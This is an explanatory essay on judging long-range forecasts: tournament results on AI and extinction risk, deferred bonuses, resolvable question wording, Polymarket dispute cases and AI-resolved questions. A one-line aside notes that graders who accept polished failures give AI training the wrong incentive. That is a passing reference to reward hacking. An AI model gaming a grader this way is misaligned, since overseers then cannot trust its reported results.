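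Experts and superforecasters disagreed strongly about the long run. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the median expert put the chance of a global catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and the chance of human extinction at 6%, while the median superforecaster put these at 9% and 1%. Few people changed their minds, although the organisers paid for persuasive arguments.

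They also promised prizes for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030, to be paid after those years, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023). For questions about later years, they tried a score that rewarded people for predicting other participants' views.

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were almost equally accurate. The best and worst groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, which could easily be due to chance. Both did far better than educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

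Both groups underestimated AI. The table gives the probabilities they assigned to the actual results on three standard language-model tests and in a mathematics competition for school students.

| Result | Superforecasters | Subject experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
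| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024. The median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Both groups also overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would be removing from the air, and the experts overestimated it by more. The experts expected faster change than the superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, but this was the better guess only for AI. That may partly explain why the overall scores were so close.

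Individual forecasters of either kind failed to beat two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that current trends would continue. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the choice of questions, many of which concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but there was only weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule and no evidence that it beat the trend rule. An employer who runs a similar test should score both rules alongside the forecasters, because otherwise it may hire the best of several people who are all less accurate than the rules.

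### What the missing correlation can show

The institute then compared people's accuracy on the 38 questions with their views on the risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. People who had done well on the early questions were no more or less worried about the long run than people who had done badly.

Superforecasters were no more accurate than the experts on these questions, despite the record in earlier tournaments that earned them their name. They gave much lower risks than the experts, but the most accurate participants didn't consistently favour lower figures. So the tournament so far gives no good reason to prefer either group's estimates, which undercuts the popular argument that the better forecasters think the world is fairly safe.

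Early accuracy could still be a guide to late accuracy despite this result. Nobody knows yet who is right about 2100, so the institute could compare early accuracy only with opinions about 2100. Suppose the true risk of some disaster is 5%. The best forecasters all say 5%, while half of the worst say 1% and half say 9%. Both groups average 5%, so accuracy and opinion are uncorrelated even though the best forecasters are much closer to the truth. Analysts should also check whether accurate forecasters agree with one another more than inaccurate ones do.

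There were also too few outcomes to rule out a modest relationship. With 169 people, a true correlation of up to about 0.15 in either direction could go undetected by chance. Luck in the scores could obscure a larger one. If luck caused 70% of the variation in people's scores on 38 questions, a true correlation of 0.27 between skill and opinion would appear as only 0.15. The 38 questions also probably had far fewer than 38 separate causes, since a single surprise about language models affected several of them.

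The next batch of questions resolves in 2030. The institute can then compare accuracy after two or three years with accuracy after eight, this time with known outcomes for both. One question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and experts 9%.

Researchers are now extending the same trust to AI models. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduced a public dashboard on which several leading models estimate the chances of catastrophe, and justified it partly by the models' near-superforecaster accuracy on ordinary questions. Alexander writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) that specialised AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on such questions, but that researchers still need to learn how far this success carries over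 to unusual ones. AI progress gives a reason for caution, because in the summer of 2026 leading forecasters put the chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year at 5%, and it did so within months. Researchers can at least run more experiments with models than with people, by training and testing the models on past events.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends frequent tournaments on AI milestones 6 to 24 months away, with separate records for machine-learning researchers, superforecasters and prediction markets. It treats using these records to judge forecasts on long-range questions as an open problem.

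### Forecasts scored after 25 years

A few long-range forecasts are already old enough to score. In 1988 and 1997, Tetlock asked small groups of specialists and generalists for probabilities over the next 5, 10 and 25 years, and he and his colleagues scored the last of them in 2022. The questions in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) were deliberately about things that rarely change. One set asked which countries would openly become nuclear powers, and the other asked where borders would move or regions break away.

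Specialists in nuclear proliferation did better than non-specialists, with an average Brier score of 0.034 against 0.057. Calibration was almost the same in both groups, but the specialists' discrimination was twice as good (0.046 against 0.023). When specialists gave a country more than a 50% chance of going nuclear, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for non-specialists. Specialists also beat a rule that always stated the true base rate, which nobody could have known in advance.

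On borders, specialist knowledge made no clear difference (0.097 against 0.092, with the specialists slightly worse), and errors grew about two and a half times as fast with the length of the forecast. An institution should therefore be wary of treating long-range forecasting as a single general skill. A good record on weapons programmes may justify some trust in a forecaster's later forecasts about weapons programmes, but very little in their forecasts about secession.

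The evidence is weaker than the statistics make it look. Only 13 people took part in 1988, including four proliferation specialists, and 34 in 1997, including eleven specialists. Tetlock and colleagues treat 126 combinations of country and period as separate observations when they test the gap, but the periods overlap and only three countries changed status. India and Pakistan tested weapons in quick succession in 1998, and North Korea did in 2006, so there may have been only two separate causes. The countries that never went nuclear add some evidence, since specialists raised fewer false alarms about them. Participants also had only about a minute per country and couldn't choose a probability between 0% and 10%.

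The study ran into the same difficulty as the tournament when it came to nuclear war. In 1997 the participants gave these average chances that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat:

| Within | Proliferation specialists | Others |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 5% | 13% |
| 25 years | 11% | 18% |
| 50 years | 29% | 30% |
| 100 years | 40% | 42% |

Nobody had used a nuclear weapon by 2022, so the specialists have the better scores on the first two rows. But their 50-year and 100-year forecasts are nearly the same as everyone else's, so those scores don't help anyone choose a figure for 2097. The specialists' lead also depends on one event not happening. Tetlock and colleagues calculate that if a nuclear weapon had been used before 2007, the specialists would have had an average Brier score of 0.85 and the others 0.73.

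Employers can check whether long-range forecasts are consistent without waiting for the outcomes. If an event has a constant chance f of happening each year, its chance of happening at least once in T years is 1 − (1 − f)ᵀ. A 1% annual risk becomes 63% over a century. Most participants who gave an event some chance of happening within five years raised their estimates too little for longer periods, and the proliferation specialists came closest to the formula. If an adviser gives a 10% chance over five years and 15% over 25, an employer can point out that a constant risk would give 41% and ask why the adviser expects the risk to fall. The adviser may have a good reason, since real risks do change. The check detects inconsistent forecasts, but a forecaster can pass it with figures that are consistently ten times too high.

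### Choose early signs of the late outcome

An employer would learn more from short-run questions if they bore directly on the late outcome. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) point out in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that questions that resolve quickly and clearly may not matter much, while the ones that matter may take decades to resolve. They recommend choosing a group of early indicators, each strongly correlated with the late outcome but only weakly with the other indicators. In their example, experts in 2015 nominated three early warning signs for a scenario in which AI severely disrupts office work by 2040.

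A bank can measure such correlations by checking its old loans for how often borrowers who missed a payment in the first year had defaulted by the tenth. Nobody can do that for a disaster that has never happened, and Karger and colleagues accept that the simplest groups of indicators are based on informed observers' hunches.

People who disagree about a late outcome can at least say in advance how much each earlier sign would change their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI risk. One side put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, the other at 0.12%. Together they looked for questions resolving by 2030 whose answers would, on average, shift their beliefs most.

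Suppose a participant puts the risk at 5% and thinks a certain warning sign has a 20% chance of appearing by 2030. They would raise their estimate to 17% if the sign appeared and lower it to 2% if it didn't. These figures are consistent, because 0.2 × 17% + 0.8 × 2% = 5%. The expected shift, or the average change in the estimate, is 0.2 × 12 + 0.8 × 3 = 4.8 percentage points. A sign with a 50% chance of appearing that would move the estimate only to 6% or 4% has an expected shift of one point and is hardly worth tracking.

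But a sign that would change one person's estimate may not settle an argument. In the 2022 tournament, the people most and least worried about AI gave surprisingly similar forecasts for 45 shorter-run indicators, according to a passage from the full report that a reader quotes below the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement. If both camps give a milestone the same probability, reaching it can't improve one camp's score relative to the other's. This may help explain why early accuracy was unrelated to views about 2100. The useful indicators are those the camps forecast differently, and there may not be many of them until the late outcome is close.

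Early results can even be misleading. Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp (2021), in *Only Time Will Tell*, study how to pay people whose work has slow effects. In one example, an employee chooses between a quick approach and a patient one. The quick approach has a 50% chance of success in every period. The patient one succeeds with probability 1 − ρᵗ in period t, where ρ is a number between ½ and 1. If ρ is 0.9 and each period is a year, the patient approach has a 10% chance of success in the first year, 41% in the fifth and 88% in the twentieth. Success before the seventh year therefore suggests that the employee took the quick approach, and a manager who promotes people on three-year results would be rewarding the wrong ones. In theory, a manager who knew the pattern could treat early failure as a good sign, but employees could then fail on purpose.

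### Hold back part of the pay

When early evidence about an employee's work is too weak, an employer can promise a reward now and settle it later. Waiting gives the employer better evidence, but it costs more because employees usually discount future money more heavily than employers do. Hoffmann and colleagues work out the best time to pay given this tradeoff.

Suppose a bank wants a loan officer to check applicants carefully, which takes $1,000 worth of effort. The bank will pay a bonus only if none of the officer's loans has defaulted by a set date. The officer discounts future money at 10% a year and the bank at 5%. The chances below are invented.

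| Bonus date | Chance of no default if careful | Chance of no default if careless | Bonus needed | Expected cost to the bank today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After 1 year | 90% | 80% | $11,000 | $9,400 |
| After 5 years | 80% | 40% | $4,000 | $2,500 |
| After 10 years | 75% | 35% | $6,500 | $3,000 |

If the bonus is decided after one year, care raises the officer's chance of getting it by only 10 percentage points, so the bonus must be large to make the effort worthwhile. After five years, care raises the chance by 40 points, so a much smaller bonus is enough. By the tenth year, the evidence is only slightly better, and the officer's impatience has become the bigger problem. The best date is the one after which the evidence improves too slowly to justify waiting longer.

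Hoffmann and colleagues prove that an employer never needs more than two payment dates for an employee who doesn't mind risk. If the employee has good offers elsewhere, an early payment can help attract them, while a later one rewards careful work. If the employee dislikes risk, the employer does better by spreading the pay over more dates and requiring better results for the same amount as time passes. The theory fits some evidence on executives, whose pay tends to arrive later in companies that have more growth opportunities and spend more on research.

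This kind of bonus rewards care but does not depend on how confident the officer was. To reward calibration, the bank would have to record each stated probability and score it with a proper scoring rule when the loan ends.

Britain has recently shortened the wait for bankers' bonuses. After the financial crisis, regulators required banks to hold back part of senior managers' bonuses so that the banks could cancel it if the profits turned out not to be real. According to the Bank of England's *PRA and FCA announce changes to banker bonuses for 2025*, the longest deferral was seven years, after which managers had to keep what they received for another six to twelve months. The PRA, the Bank's supervisory arm, first proposed cutting the seven years to five, according to its policy statement *PS21/25* (2025). The final rules went further and set a single minimum of four years for everyone whose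 work exposes a bank to serious risk. Senior managers can now receive the money in instalments from the time of the award instead of only after three years, according to *UK bankers remuneration reform* by the law firm A&O Shearman. If the instalments are equal and annual, the average wait falls from five years to two and a half.

FStech's *Bank of England halves banker bonus deferral to four years* reports that Sam Woods, the head of the PRA, defended the change as a way to reduce red tape without bringing back the reckless pay that contributed to the 2008 crisis. Regulators also encouraged banks to link bonuses more closely to failures of risk management. But a bank's caution may not be properly tested until the next crisis. If each year had a one-in-fifteen chance of a crisis starting, the chance of at least one would be 38% within seven years of an award and 24% within four. Fewer bad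 decisions will therefore come to light within the shorter period, though most would not come to light within either.

The reform also shows that the terms of a deferred reward can change before it is paid. Hoffmann and colleagues assume that an employer can commit to any contract, but banks may apply some of the new terms to bonuses they awarded in earlier years and haven't yet paid. This change favors the bankers, but an adviser waiting twenty years for a prize has to worry that the terms will get worse or that the institution will no longer exist.

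Clawback, which requires people to return money they have already received, avoids making everyone wait to be paid. But the employer then has to recover money that may already be spent, often from someone who has left and will dispute being at fault.

Putting the money in a separate fund protects the adviser if the employer changes its mind or goes bankrupt. A trustee could hold the money, apply the Brier score on a fixed date, and pay the adviser even if he or she had left. But the delay still weakens the incentive. If the fund earns 5% a year and the adviser discounts at 10%, $100 invested for twenty years is worth $39 to the adviser on the day of the forecast. The employer would have to set aside $254 to give the same incentive as $100 paid at once, or $159 for a ten-year forecast.

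## Write questions whose answers can be settled

The resolver (the person, body or procedure that settles the answer) needs a question precise enough to have only one answer. For example, a trustee who has held an adviser's bonus for ten years cannot decide whether the forecast came true if the adviser only said that war was "a serious possibility".

### How vague forecasts escape scoring

In 1951, American intelligence analysts warned that an attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who supervised their work, later asked his colleagues what odds they had meant. They had all agreed to the wording, but their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. If the attack had come, a 20% forecast would have had a Brier score of 0.64 and an 80% forecast a score of 0.04. Official definitions only partly solve the problem. US intelligence standards now define "likely" as 55% to 80%, which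 is still too wide a range to score.

Leaving out the date protects a forecaster even more. A forecast that two countries will go to war, with no deadline, can never turn out false because the war could still happen later.

In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Tetlock recorded how experts defended forecasts that had failed. Some said they had been almost right. Experts who had expected the Soviet Communist Party to stay in power, for example, argued that the hardliners' coup of August 1991 had nearly succeeded. Others said only the timing was off. Experts whose forecasts had come true were much less likely to say they had been almost wrong.

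These defences are sometimes true, but a stated probability already allows for them. An adviser who says 70% has left a 30% chance for bad luck, including near misses. An employer can also test the claim about timing by asking how likely the same event is by each of several dates. *Whether Is Not When* (2026), a study of the prediction market Polymarket, calls such a set of questions a "deadline ladder" and uses it to separate whether an event will happen from when.

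Suppose an adviser gives an 80% chance of war by the end of 2027, 85% by the end of 2028 and 90% by the end of 2029. If war starts in mid-2028, the Brier scores are 0.64, 0.02 and 0.01. The adviser scores poorly for expecting the war too early but well for foreseeing it. Because all three answers depend on one event, they count as little more than one outcome in judging the adviser's skill.

### Rewriting one forecast

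The table turns a vague warning into a question that a stranger could settle.

| Forecast | What people could still argue about |
|---|---|
| "War between the two countries is a serious possibility." | How likely the adviser thinks it is |
| "There is a 30% chance of war between the two countries." | How long to wait |
| "There is a 30% chance of war between them by the end of 2028." | Whether a border clash is a war |
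| "There is a 30% chance that fighting between their armed forces will kill at least 1,000 people in 2027 or in 2028." | Whose count of the dead to use |
| The same, "according to the best estimate of the Uppsala Conflict Data Program", a Swedish university project that counts deaths in armed conflicts | Which edition to use, whether militias count, and what to do if the project closes |
| The same, "in the first edition that covers the year in question. Deaths in fighting that involves only militias don't count. If no estimate for 2028 has appeared by the end of 2029, three named historians will decide by majority." | Very little |

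The final version of the question is clear, but its answer may not be what the employer wanted to know. A month of air raids that kills 900 people would not count as a war. Neither would fighting that kills 600 people in December 2028 and another 600 in January. An employer with staff in one of the capitals may care much more about whether the airport will stay open.

The employer can look for such gaps before anyone makes a forecast by inventing a dozen plausible outcomes and deciding which should count. If the rule gives the wrong answer for several of them, it needs a different threshold or a second question. Some mismatch will usually remain, so the adviser's 30% applies only to the question as written and may mislead anyone who reads it as the chance of "war" in the ordinary sense.

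### When the resolver makes mistakes

A resolver can give the wrong answer even to a precise question. Suppose the resolver errs at random with probability e, whether or not the event happened, and the adviser believes the event has probability p.

1. The event happens and the resolver correctly records "yes" with probability p(1 − e).
2. The event doesn't happen but the resolver wrongly records "yes" with probability (1 − p)e.
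3. The total chance of a recorded "yes" is p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e, which simplifies to p(1 − 2e) + e.

A proper scoring rule rewards the adviser for predicting what the resolver will record, so the best report is the total in step 3, not p.

| Adviser's belief | Best report if e is 2% | Best report if e is 5% | Best report if e is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 5.9% | 10.8% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
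| 95% | 93.2% | 90.5% | 86% |

Random errors in recording outcomes push every report towards 50% and do the most damage to forecasts of rare events. At an error rate of 5%, an adviser who believes the chance of an accident is 1% should report almost 6%, and about five out of six recorded accidents would be mistakes.

An employer who knows the error rate, e, can recover an adviser's belief from the reported probability, q, by calculating (q − e)/(1 − 2e). But errors make skill slower to detect. With a perfect resolver, telling a 70% forecaster from a 90% one took about 165 outcomes. If e is 10% and both advisers allow for it, they report 66% and 82%, and the same test takes about 275 outcomes.

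A resolver who leans one way causes a different problem. Suppose the resolver never misses a real war but also records one in 20% of the cases where none took place. An adviser who believes the chance of war is 10% should report 28%. If the lean is constant, the employer can correct for it as before. In practice it is likely to vary with the wording of the question, the week's headlines or the resolver's own interests. The employer then ends up paying people to predict the resolver, and someone who knows the resolver well can outscore someone who knows more about the two countries. (Graders who accept polished failures create the same incentive in AI training.)

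### How Polymarket settles disputes

Polymarket, where people trade in cryptocurrency, shows what can happen when large sums depend on the resolver. It leaves disputed results to the holders of a separate cryptocurrency token called UMA. Kota (2026), in *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, describes the procedure:

1. Someone puts down a deposit and proposes an answer.
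2. The answer stands unless someone else challenges it within a set period of between two hours and two days. People challenge only about 1.5% of proposals.
3. After a challenge, UMA holders vote, which takes two to four days. Each vote counts in proportion to the tokens behind it.
4. Voters who choose the "incorrect" answer lose some of their tokens.

Most challenges are routine. In *The Oracle Is Not Enough*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined 3,323 UMA votes and found that in 54% of them the verdict was only that someone had proposed an answer too early.

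The weakness is in the fourth step, because the vote itself defines the correct answer. *SoK* (2025), a review of decentralised prediction markets, points out that voters gain by agreeing with the majority, which isn't necessarily the same as telling the truth. The system often works anyway, because voters expect each other to vote for the truth when it is obvious. But a small holder who thinks the largest holders favour a wrong answer has a reason to follow them. In late 2025 the five largest wallets controlled 45.6% of the votes.

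Voters may also have bets on the result. According to Finance Magnates' *Polymarket's Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions*, a Wall Street Journal analysis of blockchain records linked at least 60% of active UMA voters to Polymarket accounts. In about one in five disputes, at least one voter had bet on the outcome.

Liu and colleagues explain how a voter could exploit this. Suppose everyone knows that an event didn't happen, so "yes" contracts cost two cents. Someone who buys a million of them for $20,000 and then swings the vote collects $1 million. UMA relies partly on the fear that a corrupt vote would lower its token's value, but that loss has no fixed relation to the profit from a particular market. In March 2025, a $7 million market on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the United States was settled as "yes", although Liu and colleagues say that public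 evidence showed no qualifying agreement.

### A peace deal and a bitcoin sale

In the spring of 2026, Polymarket's users bet on whether the United States and Iran would reach a "permanent peace deal" by various dates. The two governments announced a memorandum of understanding just before the 15 June deadline. By then, trading across all the dates had reached about $345 million, as Dina (2026) reported in *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck*. (Less than that was at stake, since the same contract can change hands many times.)

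The rules required the agreement to state that hostilities had ended or would permanently cease, and temporary deals didn't count. CTech's *Was the Iran deal real?* describes both readings. The memorandum promised an "immediate and permanent end to military operations", but it also gave the two sides 60 days to negotiate a final agreement. Losing bettors added that nobody had formally signed it until 17 June. The rules also accepted clear public confirmation by both governments, and supporters of "yes" pointed to statements from Trump and from Iran's Supreme National Security Council.

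The contracts stayed on sale during the dispute, so people could bet on how the voters would read the rules, as Chepkova (2026) notes in *Polymarket's $354M Iran Dispute Exposes Prediction Markets' Settlement Problem*. By then the price reflected expectations about the resolver at least as much as expectations about peace.

"Yes" won the vote. More than 99% of the voting power was on that side while voting was still under way, according to The Block's *Trump comments fuel dispute over Polymarket's $120 million 'permanent' Iran peace deal* (2026). One losing bettor calculated that seven holders had supplied just over half of the votes. NEWSru.co.il's *Меморандум о прекращении огня между США и Ираном вызвал конфликт* (2026) reports 565 voters and at least three wallets that had both bet on "yes" and voted for it. Those wallets' owners had a real conflict of interest, but the vote was so lopsided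 that this is weak evidence that bettors changed the result.

"Yes" was a defensible reading because the rules concerned what the agreement said, not whether the peace would last. But two days after the deadline, Trump told reporters he might start bombing again, and CTech later reported continued attacks by both sides. A trader who correctly expected the fighting to resume could still lose the bet.

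A later contract on the same talks is much stricter. According to Orrery's *US-Iran Final Nuclear Deal by…?*, it counts only a written agreement that follows from the June memorandum and sets at least one measurable limit on Iran's nuclear programme. That should be easier to settle, but it is a question about nuclear policy, so it won't help people who wanted to know whether the war was over.

The other dispute concerned Strategy, a company that holds large amounts of bitcoin. Traders bet on whether it would sell any by 31 May 2026. It sold 32 bitcoins between 26 and 31 May but disclosed the sale only after the deadline. The Block's *Two traders sue Polymarket over disputed resolution of Strategy bitcoin sale market* (2026) reports that the market resolved to "no" on 3 June, after a UMA vote. Two traders who had bet on "yes" sued Polymarket a month later. They allege that Polymarket, after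 the fact, added wording that in effect required public confirmation by the deadline.

The company's own filing established the sale, and nobody needed to interpret a word like "permanent", but the question lacked a rule about whether the sale or the news of it had to meet the deadline. One more sentence would have been enough, such as "A sale counts if it takes place by 31 May and the company discloses it by 31 July." Without that sentence, a forecaster who had correctly given the sale a 90% chance would have received a Brier score of 0.81 instead of 0.01.

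Liu and colleagues propose letting anyone who thinks a vote was wrong put down a deposit and appeal to an independent reviewer, who could take tokens from dishonest voters and compensate their victims. That might have corrected the minerals market. They accept that it wouldn't help with questions they consider ambiguous, such as the bitcoin sale, because a reviewer can't punish voters for missing a correct answer that doesn't exist.

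### Official sources, panels and votes

| Resolver | Best suited to | Main weakness | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed official source | Figures that an agency publishes regularly | The agency may stop publishing, or may measure something too narrow | Name the edition that counts and a backup source |
| An expert panel | Questions that need judgment | Members may be slow, biased or dependent on the employer | Let both sides choose the members, and hide the forecasts from them |
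| A vote of token holders | Markets whose users won't trust any single operator | Voters gain by joining the majority and may have bets | Exclude voters with bets, and allow an appeal |

Kalshi, a regulated American exchange, combines the first two. Its staff check outcomes against sources they named in advance, and a committee reviews ambiguous cases. Kota points out that users must then trust a single company. This problem is worse when an employer rules on its own advisers' forecasts, because the employer saves money whenever it rules against them.

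Like Kalshi, most institutions should use an official source first and a panel for whatever the source can't settle. An employer and an adviser who can agree on three people they both trust would gain little from a token vote.

### Letting software write and settle questions

Writing good questions is slow work, and so is settling them. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, had AI models do both:

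1. The models read 2,500 texts, mostly news articles, and proposed 14,073 rough questions about the next few months.
2. Other models searched the web and added exact conditions to each question.
3. A third set rated every question for quality, ambiguity and whether software could settle it. Only questions with top marks on all three survived.
4. After the removal of duplicates, 1,499 questions remained.
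5. Once the deadlines had passed, three copies of Google's Gemini 3 Pro looked up each answer, and a model from Anthropic, Opus 4.5, was consulted on the 131 questions where they disagreed.

An expert then carefully settled 100 of the questions by hand. The software had answered two incorrectly and had answered two more that nobody could properly settle. The researchers estimate an error rate of 4.9%, but the sample is so small that the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1.6% to 9.8%. If only the two wrong answers count as errors, an adviser who is 95% sure should report about 93%.

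The expert found that three of the hundred questions couldn't be settled because of problems with their sources. A US government shutdown had stopped one set of statistics, and the sources named in the other two questions didn't publish the required figure at all. Question writers should therefore find last month's figure in the named source before relying on it for next month's.

The researchers put the share of unusable questions from the automated system at about 4%, against about 8% on Metaculus, a forecasting website where people write the questions. The comparison somewhat favors the software, because Metaculus's figure counts only questions it cancelled, while the automated system cancelled just 5 of its 1,499 questions and an expert had to find the other unusable ones. When outside forecasters reviewed 149 of the automated questions in advance, they rejected 8% as ambiguous or otherwise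 flawed.

Software can also help settle questions that people wrote. Kota had three models from different companies settle 1,189 Kalshi questions from the same search results. The best method of combining their answers was right 83.4% of the time. Letting the models debate first reduced this to about 76%, because some models abandoned correct answers when others confidently disagreed. On the 47% of questions where all three agreed and were confident, they were right 97.9% of the time, which implies an accuracy of only about 71% on the rest. An institution could let software settle those questions and pay people to settle the others. Bosse and colleagues found that a careful check by hand took 13 minutes on average.

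Predicting which questions will be disputed is harder. Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, gave models the rules of 1,098 Polymarket questions, half of which had led to disputes. The best model identified the disputed ones with 57% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Wen and colleagues conclude that disputes come mainly from unexpected events and conflicting reports, not from poor wording. But many challenges arise because someone proposed an answer too early, which can't be predicted from the rules. The bitcoin rules probably looked clear until a sale took place just before the deadline and the news came just after it. This is a reason to test a rule on hypothetical scenarios as well as proofread it.

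In the same study, models that could search the web agreed with the final UMA ruling in up to 89.6% of 259 disputed markets. This makes them good predictors of how the voters rule, but it doesn't show how often the models or the voters were right.

If AI models also make the forecasts, an institution should use a different model, or people, to settle the questions. Kota found that even models from different companies tended to make the same mistakes, and a forecaster that misreads a question the same way as the resolver will earn a better score for it. In the study by Bosse and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro was both the main resolver and the best forecaster, with a Brier score of 0.134 against 0.149 for OpenAI's GPT-5. Shared mistakes probably don't explain that lead. If 2% of the answers were wrong, the two models' scores would have had to differ by about 0.75 on each of those questions to produce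 the whole gap. With a less accurate resolver, or two forecasters closer in skill, shared mistakes could decide which one scored better.

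## Score reports when no outcome will come

Nobody will ever know exactly how many deaths a national mask mandate would have prevented in the United States in 2020, because the country had no such mandate and no one can rerun the year. A later deadline, a clearer question or a fairer resolver won't help. Governments still have to make decisions that depend on questions like this, so they need some other way to reward advisers for honest answers.

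### Why a pair of conditional forecasts misleads

Governments are more likely to impose a mask mandate when a pandemic is bad, so a mandate is also a sign that many people are dying. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) explains that this is why the difference between a forecast conditional on a mandate and one conditional on no mandate does not measure the mandate's effect.

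Suppose a pandemic is equally likely to be mild or severe, and a mandate always cuts deaths by 10%. All the figures in this example are invented.

| Pandemic | Chance that the government imposes a mandate | Deaths without a mandate | Deaths with a mandate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 20% | 100,000 | 90,000 |
| Severe | 80% | 500,000 | 450,000 |

1. If there is a mandate, the chance that the pandemic is severe is 80%. The honest forecast is 0.8 × 450,000 + 0.2 × 90,000 = 378,000 deaths.
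2. If there is no mandate, that chance is 20%. The honest forecast is 0.2 × 500,000 + 0.8 × 100,000 = 180,000 deaths.
3. The mandate therefore seems to cost 198,000 lives, although it would save 30,000 on average.

Both forecasts are correct, and a proper scoring rule would reward them. The bias would disappear if the government decided by tossing a coin, because the decision would then be unrelated to how bad the pandemic was. A city might choose at random which districts get a small programme first, but no government will decide on a national mandate that way.

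Karger and colleagues instead ask how many people will die if the government imposes the mandate immediately and everything else stays the same, and compare the answer with an ordinary forecast of deaths. The word "immediately" matters because a forecaster asked about a mandate next year would have to guess what state the country will be in by then. The difference between the two answers estimates the mandate's effect on deaths, but only the ordinary forecast will have an outcome to score it against.

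### Check a few claims and multiply the reward

Some questions have no outcome only because finding the answer costs too much. An employer may have a thousand factual claims to assess but only enough money to investigate fifty. An audit, which checks a randomly chosen share of the claims, can then reward honesty on all of them.

Suppose the employer checks 5% of claims and multiplies the payment for each checked claim by 20. An adviser who would earn S dollars for a claim if the employer checked everything now has a 5% chance of earning 20S and otherwise earns nothing. The expected payment is 0.05 × 20S = S, so the same report still maximises expected pay.

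However, the payment becomes much less predictable. For example, an adviser might make 100 independent claims, honestly report a 70% probability for each, and earn $100 minus $100 times the Brier score on each claim.

| How the employer checks | Expected total | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Every claim | $7,900 | $183 |
| Exactly 5 of the 100, paying 20 times as much for each | $7,900 | $820 |
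| Each claim with a separate 5% chance, paying 20 times as much | $7,900 | $3,540 |

The last method is the riskiest because the number of checks also varies (the adviser might face two or ten). Fixing the number in advance removes most of that risk and has no downside.

Higher stakes can still distort reports. On a claim that the employer checks, the adviser in the example earns $1,820 if it is true and $1,020 if it is false. A risk-averse adviser can narrow that gap by reporting a figure closer to 50%. The employer can avoid this by paying in lottery tickets, as Sah and colleagues did in their experiment on advice. The score then determines the chance of winning one fixed prize, and an adviser who wants the prize should maximise that chance regardless of their attitude to risk.

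The employer should draw the sample publicly, after the reports are in, so that nobody can concentrate on the claims that will be checked. In practice, the employer also can't check too small a share of the claims. If it checks one in a thousand, the multiplier is 1,000, and advisers have to believe that it would pay $91,000 for one good forecast.

### Predicting a researcher's verdicts

The second part of *Amplifying generalist research via forecasting* describes a small 2019 experiment that used random checks on historical claims. Elizabeth Van Nostrand, an independent researcher known for checking the claims in popular books, chose ten claims from a history of industrialisation in Europe. One was that Britain's laws before the Industrial Revolution favoured industry more than those on the continent. She spent three minutes on each claim and made a first estimate of its accuracy. Nineteen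 forecasters then predicted what she would conclude after about 45 minutes of research.

The organisers randomly chose eight of the ten claims for her to investigate, and she spent six hours on them. The forecasters didn't know which eight she would check, so they had a reason to work on all ten.

Their combined forecast had an average logarithmic score of about −0.5, roughly the score for giving a 70% chance to something that turns out to be true. Van Nostrand's own first estimates scored about −4, roughly the score for giving it a 5% chance. A group of online crowdworkers did about as badly, but they didn't know whose conclusions they were predicting.

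The forecasters cost about 20% more than asking Van Nostrand directly. The first part of the same report estimates that a dollar spent on them bought 73% as much information as a dollar spent on her. Most of the improvement came from the first two predictions on each question, so a smaller group might have been more cost-effective. Forecasters could also be worth paying if they answered hundreds of questions and she checked only a few.

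The experiment didn't test whether people would work as hard if Van Nostrand were going to check 5% of the claims, because she checked 80%. She also read the forecasters' sources, with their opinions removed, before reaching her verdicts, and this may have moved the verdicts towards the forecasters' predictions.

If Van Nostrand had misunderstood British law, forecasters who shared the mistake or anticipated it would have scored better, as with any biased resolver. The organisers suggest also asking forecasters what they themselves believe. Someone who accurately predicts a researcher's verdicts but disagrees with one of them may know something the researcher doesn't.

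A government could use the same method for the mask question by paying a panel to study it for a year and treating the panel's verdict as the outcome. But everyone would have to trust the panel, and the government would have to wait for the verdict.

### Pay forecasters to predict each other

Reciprocal scoring uses a peer-based score, which compares a report with other people's reports instead of an outcome, so it needs no judge. Karger and colleagues recruit forecasters with good track records, divide them into groups that can't communicate, and pay each person for coming close to the median answer of another group. Forecasters who expect the other group to aim for the truth should aim for it too. The organisers of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament used a similar score for questions about the distant future.

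The obvious danger is that everybody settles on an easy answer. Karger and colleagues illustrate this with three forecasters who win a prize only if they all give the same estimate of how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. Each can answer 0 without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling.

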